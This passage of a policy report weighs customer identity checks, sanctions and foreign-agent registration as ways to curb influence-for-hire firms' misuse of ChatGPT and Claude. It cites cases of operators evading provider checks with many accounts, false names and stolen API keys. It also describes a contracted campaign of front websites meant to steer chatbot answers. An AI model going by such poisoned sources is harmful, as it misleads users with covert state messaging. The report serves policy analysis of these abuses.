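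The cloud platforms mostly track accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes the standard practice as confirming which account is making a request and keeping traceable logs, and distinguishes this from "full regulatory KYC". Amazon's Bedrock gives each customer credentials and can log what the customer does. Google's Vertex AI keeps audit logs, but customers have to switch on the ones that record access to data. Its abuse monitoring has a standard tier of 90 days and a 60-day tier for certain powerful models in dual-use settings. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Logs help an investigator who already suspects an account, but LKM's campaign lasted months, and a 30-day log would no longer hold most of a campaign that long unless something had flagged it earlier.

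When providers do require documents, it is often for access to their most capable models. Influence firms can manage without those, because a firm that failed verification for the best model could still write ten-word comments with an older one. In the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, the users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models, and it concerned copying a model's abilities, not running an influence campaign.

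### What US law requires

The United States came closest to a general know-your-customer (KYC) rule for computing in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal carried out a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers.

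*Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, lists what companies and their resellers would have had to collect: names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify any foreign owner who held at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. If a company could not verify a customer's identity, it would have had to monitor the account more closely or close it.

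Under the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, a provider would have learned little about an influence firm's clients. The proposal defines a customer as whoever contracts with the cloud company, which excludes a politician who hires an agency that rents a server. It also dealt with rented infrastructure, so it would not have covered an ordinary chatbot subscription.

The proposal seems to have stalled. In March 2025, AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, still listed it as proposed. The proposal is also missing from a summary of the Commerce Department's 2025 plans by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, although that summary is incomplete. There is no known final rule or formal withdrawal.

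A newer US rule does require customer checks, but for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them. The government wants to stop companies based in Macau, or in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, from renting computing power that it won't let them buy. It had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

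The rule applies above a very high threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. LKM's articles would have needed a tiny fraction of that. The rule does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to ask a marketing agency what it is writing.

A client check could borrow one idea from US chip controls. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires the final recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who might use the chips remotely. A provider could likewise require an agency to identify its clients. But a chip buyer may be an honest intermediary with a licence to protect, whereas an influence firm makes its living by hiding who its clients are. The provider would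 therefore need to see a contract or an invoice rather than rely on the name the agency gives.

For the ordinary use of a model, then, American providers decide largely for themselves how much to ask.

### The Politology invoices

In July 2026 All Eyes on Wagner published invoices that show how little a provider may know about a paying customer. The invoices were for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in April and May, at a little over €20 a month each. The billing address was a residential building with tourist rentals on Gran Vía, in central Madrid. One of the OpenAI invoices was in the name of a man who had recently spent three months at the French embassy in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Local media linked to Russia had been running a smear campaign against him.

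By matching the email addresses to other online accounts, the researchers identified the buyer as Artur Tevosyan, whom they describe as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. Politology was once the influence arm of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, and Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls it. One of the addresses contained a pen name that Tevosyan had used in Russian ultranationalist circles.

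When the researchers shared their findings, OpenAI connected the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. It said the users had mainly translated and summarised text, especially press reviews about the Central African Republic, and done research with public sources. All Eyes on Wagner points out that such tasks would not set off a provider's safeguards.

The Claude account seems to have done more. It was probably the account behind the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic, which also produced staff contracts and forged government documents. Anthropic does not name the user, but its description of Politology's media coordinator in Bangui fits Tevosyan.

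A passport check would have made the false name harder to use, but it might not have kept Tevosyan out. He had lived in France for years and ran his own translation company in Paris from June 2023 until the end of 2025. If OpenAI had verified that company and asked what it wanted ChatGPT for, "translation" would have been a true and unremarkable answer. His real name would have worried only someone who already knew it, as the researchers did from months of work on leaked Politology documents.

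Tevosyan was working for a Russian state network, so the invoices are poor evidence of how commercial firms behave. An agency like Comm&Sense has a trading name and an office, and probably wants its invoices made out to the company. Its billing details may be accurate without showing that it runs fake accounts or who is paying for them.

### Five customers against four checks

An identity check would have worked best against the Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts, whom Anthropic calls GTG-54006. This person worked alone from Gaibandha District and had Claude invent news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator meant the stories for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube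 and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters who could not read well, and wanted simple language "so even village people understand".

The operator's program produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 detailed stories and 1,500 image prompts. It wrote 15 headlines per run, which implies about 100 runs, or an average of three or four for each of the 29 accounts, so none of the accounts may have looked busy. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because matching videos turned up on several platforms, but it found no sign that they had reached a wider audience.

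OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation. If a provider had applied such a limit to every account, the operator would have needed valid documents from 28 other people. The operator might have borrowed some from relatives and bought others from criminals, but each would have taken time or money to get. Phone numbers are a much weaker barrier. In a separate case, Anthropic found that users working for Iranian state bodies had registered and verified Claude accounts with foreign numbers.

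The table applies the four checks to this operator and four other customers. The entries are inferences, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it ever asked any of these customers for documents.

| Customer | Legal identity | Ownership | Intended use | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM | Passes | Probably passes | Passes with "web articles"; fails if it has to list the sites | Could reveal who paid, if anyone did |
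| BBS | Passes if it signs up as a company | Probably passes | Passes with "countering disinformation" unless someone inspects the product | May have had no buyer to name |
| Comm&Sense | Passes | Probably passes | Passes with "marketing copy" | Could reveal the presumed client |
| Politology buyer | Exposes the false name; a real ID might pass | No company to check if he signs up as an individual | Passes with "translation" | Works only if he admits whom he works for |
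| Bangladeshi operator | Could stop most of the 29 accounts | No company to check | Has to lie | May have had no client |

The three companies in the table would probably have passed an identity check, because they really were registered agencies. Only questions about use or clients that were hard to answer vaguely could have caught them. If asked what it wanted Claude for, LKM could have said that it published web articles with good search rankings. If asked for the address of every site, it would have had to lie or hand over a list of 70 newsrooms on one host. Comm&Sense could have called its comments social media copy, so a better question would be whether it planned to post the text from accounts that hid their connection to the client.

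Critics of KYC are right that many dishonest firms would lie about how they plan to use a model, but a false declaration would still make misuse easier to prove. If Comm&Sense had promised in writing not to write for fake accounts, OpenAI would only have had to show that it broke the promise, without first working out whether ten-word comments about the president were part of a covert campaign. The provider can also compare a firm's prompts with the use it declared.

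Identity checks have a different use against companies, which is to make bans last. If OpenAI had required a registration number and the ID of a responsible employee, it could have recognised Comm&Sense on its return, whatever email address the firm used. If the firm then registered a new company, an ownership check could show that the same people were behind it. In this trade, ownership checks seem more useful for that purpose than for sorting companies by nationality.

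Verified details would also help settle disputes like the one over BBS's name. If the account holder had verified as a business, a registration number would show which of the two Turkish companies it was, or that it was neither.

Checking customers at sign-up doesn't help when someone else takes over a verified account. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, the attacker worked for about three weeks with a stolen API key, and the provider would have seen a legitimate customer the whole time.

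### Who pays for the checks

LKM could have produced its registration papers in minutes, but some of the people who most need easy access to a model could not produce valid documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject expired documents, and a dissident in exile may be able to renew a passport only at the embassy of the government they fled. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which would help many exiles, but not those still waiting for one.

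For dissidents, the record is also a danger. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, that the data is encrypted, and that nobody uses it for training or marketing, but also that it will share the data where a valid legal process requires it. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 lists templates of facial geometry among the data it can collect. Unlike a password, a face can't be changed after a leak. According to TechRadar, some users were already worried about how the company would store their data. Someone criticising a government from inside the country might reasonably decide not to use Claude.

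Small users can get stuck for more trivial reasons. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes trying to verify with a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer then changed the account name to match a passport but could not try again. This is one person's report, and nobody has published how often this happens, but OpenAI's rules say staff cannot manually override a result, which is harsh when the system makes mistakes like this one.

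Industry groups raised similar objections to the 2024 proposal for cloud companies. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the proposal would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the harm to businesses and users. Both groups represent or sympathize with the industry that would have paid for the checks. Their point about effectiveness still applies to influence firms, since a universal identity check would inconvenience millions of people and LKM would still pass it.

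Most of the burden of a client check would fall on lawful political consultants. They may be working for someone who has not yet announced a candidacy, or for a charity that fears retaliation. Client lists would also give AI companies commercially and politically valuable information. For example, an agency campaigning against a new data center would have to tell OpenAI, which needs data centers, who was paying for the campaign. A third party could hold the names instead, much as Persona holds identity documents, and release them only when the AI company had evidence of fake accounts.

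Providers could also limit who has to answer. A threshold based on spending, similar to Egan and Heim's threshold for computing power, would be simple but would target the wrong customers. The Politology subscriptions cost about €20 a month. Even LKM's nearly 9,000 articles, at perhaps 800 words each, come to about seven million words, a modest amount for a business using an API. It would make more sense to question only businesses that produce large amounts of political text for other people, asking where they will publish it and under whose name. A lawful consultancy can usually answer both questions in a few lines, while a firm like LKM has to invent an answer that its own prompts may later contradict.

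## The case for sanctioning the firms

A provider that verifies its customers' names still needs to know which names to refuse, and governments publish some of them in sanctions lists. Designation, the formal listing of a person or firm under sanctions, also lets a government do things that OpenAI and Anthropic can't, such as freeze a bank account or turn a firm's owner away at a border.

### What a designation does

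The effects of sanctions depend on which government imposes them. In the European Union, a designation freezes the target's assets and forbids EU citizens and companies to make funds available to it, directly or indirectly, as the law firm Willkie (2023) explains. Listed individuals also can't enter or travel through EU territory. In the United States, a Treasury designation freezes the target's US assets and bars American citizens and companies from doing business with it. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported these effects when the Treasury listed two Russian influence contractors in 2024. The American freeze also covers any company that designated people own at least half of, even if the company itself isn't listed.

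The BVI Financial Services Commission's *UK Sanctions List* (2024) shows that the Russian firms Britain sanctioned in October 2024 faced an asset freeze, a ban on trust services and "internet services" sanctions. The individuals it listed also got travel bans. According to *Social Design Agency*, a copy of one firm's entry on the British list, the internet measure requires social media companies, internet access services and app stores to take reasonable steps to stop people in Britain from reaching the target's content. The measure does not mention AI services.

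American law matters most for access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because American companies provide them. Those companies may not sell a subscription to a firm on the Treasury's sanctions list, and the Treasury can fine them even if they did so unknowingly. European rules forbid supplying listed firms with funds or "economic resources", but it is less clear whether a chatbot subscription counts as one.

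### Reaching the owner and the bank

When OpenAI banned STOIC's accounts, the firm kept its staff, its clients and its bank account. Sanctions could have affected all three. Banks check their customers and payments against sanctions lists, so a listed firm struggles to get paid. A client in the country that imposed the sanctions would break the law by paying it, and the owners would lose access to their money there.

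A US designation would also apply to every American provider at once. Anthropic relied on a tip from OpenAI about the Kenyan marketer, which OpenAI had no obligation to give. If the marketer had been on the Treasury's sanctions list, both companies would have had the same legal duty from the same day.

Sanctions should work best against commercial firms, which usually sell to foreigners and need to move money across borders. An agency in Paris or Tel Aviv that can't receive a bank transfer from abroad will soon lose most of its foreign clients.

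A sanctions list is of little use to a provider that doesn't know its customers, though. British entries are detailed enough to match against an identity document. For example, the UK government (2025) published one propagandist's date of birth and Russian tax number along with his name. But a provider that holds only an email address and a card number can't check a customer against those details. The buyer of the Politology subscriptions used another man's name on an invoice, and a sanctions check on that name would have found nothing.

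### Social Design Agency and Structura

The longest-running test concerns two Moscow companies. Social Design Agency (SDA) is a public relations and political technology company, in the EU's description, and Structura is its technical partner. They are the main contractors behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that copies the websites of Western newspapers and fills the copies with invented stories. Three governments have designated them, and two of the three came back for more:

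| Date | Government | Targets | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | EU | SDA and Structura, among seven people and five organisations | Fake media and government websites supporting Russia's war against Ukraine |
| March 20, 2024 | US | SDA, Structura and their heads, Ilya Gambashidze and Nikolai Tupikin | Services to the Russian government in a "foreign malign influence campaign" |
| October 28, 2024 | UK | SDA, Structura, one other agency and three senior figures | Attempts to destabilise Ukraine |
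| May 11, 2026 | UK | 49 SDA employees and a new SDA vehicle | Interference that destabilises Ukraine |
| November 16, 2026 | EU | SDA again, with 24 employees | Manipulation campaigns against the EU and its members |

The Council of the EU based the 2023 listing on a campaign it called "RRN", after a fake site named Recent Reliable News. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) identifies Gambashidze as SDA's founder and Tupikin as Structura's chief executive and owner. The Treasury's grounds, quoted in The Hacker News (2024), included building websites that impersonated government organisations and news outlets in Europe.

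SDA kept working after it was sanctioned. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, an October 2026 investigation by Lyndell for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, describes hacked correspondence between the agency and the Kremlin. In early June 2024, almost a year after the first EU listing and more than two months after the American one, an operative was assigned to find material to discredit the Paris Olympics, including guides to protecting oneself from terrorism and infections. The agency also kept a folder of press coverage to show the presidential administration what its work had achieved.

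One item in the folder was a false story from late 2023 that President Zelensky had bought yachts. Within weeks JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that a Ukrainian minister could buy a bigger yacht. If the firm was responsible, this was a striking success for a company already under EU sanctions. But the firm was collecting clippings for its paying clients and had good reason to overstate its role, and the story also ran on a site founded by an American living in Russia.

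The activity continued into 2026. The Insider (2026) links SDA to campaigns before elections in three countries:

- **Hungary, April.** Russian networks backed Viktor Orbán and warned that a victory for his rival, Péter Magyar, would bring higher prices and war with Russia.
- **Armenia, June.** Andrey Perla, whom the EU calls SDA's "chief ideologue", helped coordinate false claims about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan's health and an approaching war. SDA reported to the Kremlin on the work of a website called Yerevan First.
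- **Israel, October.** SDA used fake expert centres as well as websites. Lyndell and Aronov (2026), in *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, described the operatives as still active days before the vote.

Lyndell judges that the team has had more failures than successes since 2022. The sanctions can't explain much of that record, because it includes the year before any government had listed the firm.

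SDA was always likely to survive sanctions because its client, the Kremlin, can pay it in roubles through a Russian bank. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026), the EU says the Russian presidential administration funds, directs and supervises SDA's projects. Such a firm may have no assets in London or New York worth freezing. Its survival shows that sanctions do not stop a state contractor whose state wants to keep it, but it is weak evidence of how they would affect an advertising agency in France.

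Governments have begun sanctioning the company's staff, apparently because freezing its assets was not enough. Britain has now listed more than 60 SDA employees besides the company's leaders. Those it added in May included writers, translators and video makers, according to the UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions*. The EU's November list added caricaturists and a system administrator. A travel ban may matter more to these people than to Gambashidze. The wider Doppelgänger team recruits graduates of MGIMO, the elite university attached to Russia's foreign ministry, and a young translator with good French might hesitate to take a job that rules out ever working in France. This theory is sensible, but nobody has published evidence that staff have quit or that SDA has had to pay them more.

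The November listing also partly repeated earlier sanctions. Martin (2026) notes in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 employees and that the practical effects on SDA resemble those of its 2023 listing. The new legal regime does let the EU ban transactions involving servers and network equipment in future. Sanctions elsewhere cover fewer of SDA's staff, even in Ukraine, the country it attacks most. Manandise complains in *Банка тушкованки з прапорцем*, a Ukrainian opinion piece, that the country's sanctions register includes only two of the agency's people.

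### Rybar's price list

Rybar is a Russian pro-war media company whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Mikhail Zvinchuk, a former press officer at Russia's defence ministry, founded it with Denis Shchukin. The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* cites Russian independent media reports that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Wagner, helped finance Rybar. Rybar seems to have been looking for new clients, and in that respect it resembles an influence-for-hire firm more than SDA does.

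Britain sanctioned Rybar LLC and Zvinchuk on December 9, 2025. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* accuses the company of hiding its ties to the Russian state, running a covert network with fake "investigations" and AI-driven content, and interfering in elections in the EU and Moldova. It also says Rybar gets money from Rostec, a state corporation. The Insider's *UK sanctions staff of Russian pro-war channel Rybar* reports that Britain sanctioned ten employees on July 13, 2026, among them Shchukin, the head of the foreign-language department and the chief content officer of an X account called TEXASvsUSA.

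Britain may not have been the first to sanction Rybar, since the Digital Forensic Research Lab was already using the phrase "sanctioned Russian actor" in September 2025, when it linked Rybar to a new outlet aimed at Moldova. In 2024, the US State Department instead offered up to $10 million for information about people involved in Rybar. The reward might persuade an insider to talk, but it does not freeze Rybar's assets or forbid American companies to sell it an AI subscription.

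In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to the Rybar network, an operation it called "Fish Food". The users mostly produced content for Rybar's own channels and for X and Telegram accounts that did not mention Rybar. The main user also asked ChatGPT to translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. Rybar would run their X and Telegram accounts, set up a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa, pay for articles in French-language media and supply a network of amplifiers.

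In other, more ambitious prompts, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team that would apparently travel to Africa, recruit local agents and organise large events. The user also discussed an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most expensive project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

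OpenAI names no buyer and found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so the $600,000 is an asking price, like the millions Tal Hanan quoted. The case is also a poor before-and-after test of sanctions, because OpenAI does not date the sales material. Rybar may have written its price list before the British listing, after it, or both. OpenAI does date another request from the same user to August, months before Britain acted.

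Sanctions played no obvious part in the ban. British rules do not normally bind an American company acting outside Britain, and OpenAI describes the case as enforcement against covert influence. Even so, a designation could make a proposal like Rybar's harder to carry out. Many international dollar payments pass through American banks, so a US listing would create a risk for an African politician who tried to pay Rybar in dollars. An EU listing of the company would create a risk for a French-language newspaper in Europe that sold it space.

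### What happened to the spyware firms

Spyware companies sell governments tools to break into phones. They resemble commercial influence firms more than SDA does because they have private owners and foreign clients and depend on Western suppliers and investors.

The US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, on its Entity List in November 2021. The department said NSO had supplied spyware that foreign governments used to target journalists, activists and officials. The Entity List is an export control that requires American suppliers to get a licence but does not freeze any money. The listing still hurt NSO badly. Within weeks the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on its debts, and in 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks to buy its technology after the White House objected. But NSO survived,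 and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought control of it.

Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, faced heavier measures. The Commerce Department added several Intellexa companies to its Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed full financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, one associate and five companies, then added more names that September. Researchers saw some of Predator's servers disappear, and later saw new ones. In December 2025 Google's security researchers reported that Intellexa was still supplying its customers with ways to break into phones.

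At the end of that month the Treasury took three people connected with Intellexa off its sanctions list, and an official said they had shown that they were separating themselves from the group. Dilian remained on the list. If the three had left, the sanctions served their purpose of giving people a reason to leave. If they hadn't, the Treasury gave up some of its pressure for nothing. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because the Treasury did not publish the evidence.

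NSO's troubles are the best evidence that listing a commercial firm can scare off lenders and buyers. An influence firm would probably be less exposed, because NSO had large debts and needed expensive specialists to keep finding flaws in phones, whereas LKM needed about 70 cheap websites and a Claude account. But a small agency can't pay lawyers for years while it waits for a government to remove it from the list.

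### Washington steps back

The United States sanctioned SDA before Britain did, and AI providers give its sanctions lists the most weight. But in 2025 it closed or shrank many of the government offices that find foreign influence operations.

The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its mandate. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had inherited the Global Engagement Center's work. In August, the Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

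The administration argued that these units had drifted into policing what Americans say. Rubio accused the State Department's office of helping to silence and censor Americans. The concern has some basis, since a unit that looks for foreign messages will also read many posts by citizens who agree with those messages. But influence-for-hire firms are good at looking like such citizens, and it takes investigators to tell the two apart.

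In December 2025 the State Department went further and barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. The State Department was now using a travel ban, one of the penalties that Britain and the EU apply to SDA's staff, against people who campaign against disinformation.

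None of this cancelled the 2024 designations of SDA and Structura. American prosecutors are also still pursuing some Russian groups. Martin reports that in September 2026 they unveiled charges against an alleged member of NoName057(16), a hacking group that the EU sanctioned on the same day as SDA's staff. But the closures make new listings of influence firms less likely, because sanctions officials need someone to build the case. The closures also leave more of that work to AI providers, journalists and European governments.

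### New names and friendly governments

Firms and their outlets can return under new names. Britain designated two pro-Kremlin news sites, Euromore and Golos, in December 2025, and both stopped their regular operations. By May 2026 it had also designated Euroview and Govorit, which it described as their replacements. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a designation interrupted operations, and the interruption lasted at most five months. Britain also listed Strategic Communications Caspian 2030, which it called SDA's new vehicle for interference in former Soviet countries.

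Changing names hurts a commercial firm more than it hurts a fake news site, because clients choose a firm partly for its record, while the site's readers never knew who ran it. If Team Jorge changed its name, it would have to tell potential clients about its old campaigns to impress them, and could reveal its identity to a reporter posing as a client.

Governments can also sanction the firms' suppliers, which have fewer reasons to hide. Britain sanctioned Aeza Group in November 2025 for hosting SDA's campaigns. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned Media Land, its owner and its sister company ML.Cloud, according to Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026). Media Land sells "bulletproof" hosting, which means it ignores complaints about what its customers do.

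Politics limits who gets listed. SDA and Rybar serve the Russian government, which Britain and the EU were already sanctioning heavily. The firms that OpenAI and Anthropic have named are in Israel, the Philippines, France and Turkey, all American allies or partners. A government may be reluctant to sanction a company from a friendly country, especially if that country's government is the client, as Israel's was for the marketing firm that invented an American think tank. The United States did list NSO, an Israeli firm, but that took years of reporting on hacked journalists and activists.

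Evidence is another obstacle. The EU has to give reasons for each listing, and its courts can annul one if the evidence doesn't support those reasons. For SDA, governments could draw on leaked documents and the findings of American investigators, who seized the campaign's web domains. Even so, the UK government warns that some of its analysis comes from open sources and that other information might contradict it. The public case against BBS relies largely on what Anthropic has reported. A firm like BlackCore would be even harder to list because it is so hard to identify.

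The legal grounds are also narrow. Britain listed SDA under its Russia regulations for destabilising Ukraine, and the EU's newer regime covers destabilising activity by Russia. A 2018 US executive order allows sanctions for interference in US elections. The Malaysian platform and LKM's articles about Congo fit none of these, unless someone shows a link to Russia or a US election. Britain did list the Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor in 2022 under its anti-corruption rules, so it might be able to sanction a firm that bribed officials, but selling a thousand fake accounts is not bribery.

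The influence targets that Britain and the EU announced in May, July and November 2026 all worked for the Russian state or helped to spread its messages. The EU's June round included a public relations specialist, but Euronews' *An influencer and a bishop among EU-sanctioned pro-Russian actors* (2026) describes the specialist as pro-Russian too. The nearest thing to a purely commercial case is slightly older. According to a UK government notice, on the day Britain listed Rybar it also sanctioned Sichuan Anxun, a private Chinese hacking contractor better known as i-Soon. Documents leaked in 2024 showed i-Soon advertising a system for controlling opinion on Twitter. Britain used its cyber regulations, which cover hacking and would probably not have applied if i-Soon had sold only the Twitter system.

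## The case for licensing or registering the trade

A government can sanction an influence-for-hire firm only after it has built a case, and selling a thousand fake accounts may not break any law. Licensing or registration would set rules for the whole trade in advance. A firm that hid its client would then commit an offence even if no one could prove that the campaign had changed a vote.

### Four kinds of rule

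Proposals to regulate the trade mix up four different instruments:

- A licence to operate would make it illegal to sell influence services without a government's permission. Britain and France already license private security guards this way. No government is known to have proposed a licence for influence firms.
- A public register makes firms declare their foreign clients. This has the most support. The United States has had one since 1938, Britain and France have created their own, and the European Commission proposed common EU rules in December 2023.
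- Export control would require a firm to get permission before it sold an influence tool abroad. The idea comes from the regulation of spyware, and it also lacks a government sponsor.
- Advertising disclosure makes whoever pays for a political message put their name on it. The European Commission proposed the EU's version in 2021, and it has applied since October 2025.

One advantage of both the registers and the advertising rules is that an official only has to determine who paid for a message and whether the public was told, not whether the message is true.

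### The American register

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) before the Second World War to expose foreign propaganda. It hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*. Agents must register with the Justice Department, file their contracts, report their payments and label what they publish.

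FARA's definitions are broad. Political activity includes anything intended to influence "any section of the public within the United States" on policy. A foreign principal, the law's term for the client, can be a company or a private individual as well as a government. The law therefore covers a firm in Ohio that runs fake accounts for a foreign ministry. But the agent has to act within the United States and the client has to be foreign, so the law probably doesn't cover a firm that runs the same accounts from Tel Aviv or Manila, or a firm in Ohio with an American client.

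Enforcement has been weak for most of the law's history. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, describes decades of neglect, a revival after a critical audit in 2016, and a retreat in 2025. That year, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and, in the same memo, limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". Prosecutors brought no significant new FARA cases in 2025. A proposed rule to narrow the exemptions stalled, and the Justice Department published 17 advisory opinions, then took them down. Registrations still rose slightly, so lawful firms apparently kept complying.

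A 2024 court ruling, *Attorney General v. Wynn*, created another gap. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the client. The government therefore can't sue to make a firm register a finished campaign, and influence campaigns are often finished before anyone discovers them. Prosecutors can still bring criminal charges for five years after the agent's last act, but they must prove the agent knew the conduct was illegal. A bill in Congress, the Foreign Agents Transparency Act, would restore the power to order late registration.

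There were signs of renewed interest in late 2026. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) reports that on September 16 the Justice Department warned unregistered agents that they could face penalties. The department's list of illegal methods included "false affiliations" and "covert funding", which fairly describe influence-for-hire. But the foreign-agent case that prosecutors announced two months later concerned alleged surveillance of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

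Six states now have their own versions of FARA. Most apply only to clients from a short list of adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran, so they would not cover work for a client in Kinshasa or Abu Dhabi. Arkansas can fine a wilful offender up to $2,000 per violation, which would do little to deter a firm that charges what Tal Hanan asked for a presidential campaign.

### What Clock Tower X disclosed

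When a firm registers, the public can learn who hired it and how much the contract is worth. Clock Tower X is an American company led by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. It registered on September 18, 2025, for a $6 million contract that ran to the end of the year, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). The client was the State of Israel, which paid through the advertising group Havas.

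The contract submitted to the Justice Department promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This meant the firm would publish pages in the hope that chatbots such as ChatGPT would draw on them when people asked about Israel. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, and Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* both quote the promise. At least 80% of the content was to be tailored to young adults and teenagers, and the firm had to reach 50 million impressions a month.

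Later paperwork gives more detail about the money but less about the work. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement listing $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total, as "Digital Advertising". The filing describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism but does not mention chatbots or show that the job had ever included influencing AI models.

The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* lists 11 websites that Clock Tower X made for Israel. The institute, a think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft and is critical of US military support for Israel, puts the firm's total pay at $46.5 million over a year. The sites have names like Paxpoint and Justorium and look independent at first glance, but they carry a disclosure. An Allyvia.org article that the firm filed in February 2026 states at the bottom that the firm distributes it "on behalf of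 the State of Israel". Because of this disclosure, the sites are not covert in the way that LKM's 70 fake newsrooms were.

Labels work badly when people get an article's content through a chatbot, though. If ChatGPT summarises an article from Allyvia, the user may never see the label at the bottom. FARA requires the firm to label what it distributes, but doesn't require an AI company to repeat the label. Nobody outside the firm can tell how often this happens. Parscale's team said in April 2026 that chatbots were using its material, but refused to provide data.

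The disclosure also had gaps. Since November 2025, Americans have received text messages from groups calling themselves Friends for Peace and Partners in Peace that link to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. The Quincy Institute connects the messages to Clock Tower X, which paid SparkFire Technologies, an AI chatbot company, more than $6 million to lead the campaign. A FARA lawyer told Responsible Statecraft that the messages should have disclosed the Israeli connection. In a separate campaign, the firm Bridges Partners received $900,000 to pay 14 to 18 influencers, none of whom had registered.

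Even so, reporters could find these gaps because they started with a contract, a list of payments and the names of subcontractors. There are no equivalent papers for LKM or Comm&Sense, whose clients remain unknown.

### Britain's scheme

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on July 1, 2025. Anyone who agrees to carry out political influence activities in Britain at the direction of a foreign power has to register the arrangement. Public communications count unless it is reasonably clear that the foreign power is behind them, so the wording fits fake grassroots accounts well. A stricter tier, which started with Russia and Iran, covers almost any work those governments direct in Britain.

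The scheme's main limit is its definition of a foreign power, which covers governments, their agencies and ruling parties but not ordinary companies, private individuals or opposition parties. If Konstantin Rudnev's supporters had hired a British firm to clear his name, the firm would not have had to register. The scheme is also too new to have much of an enforcement record.

### France after the municipal elections

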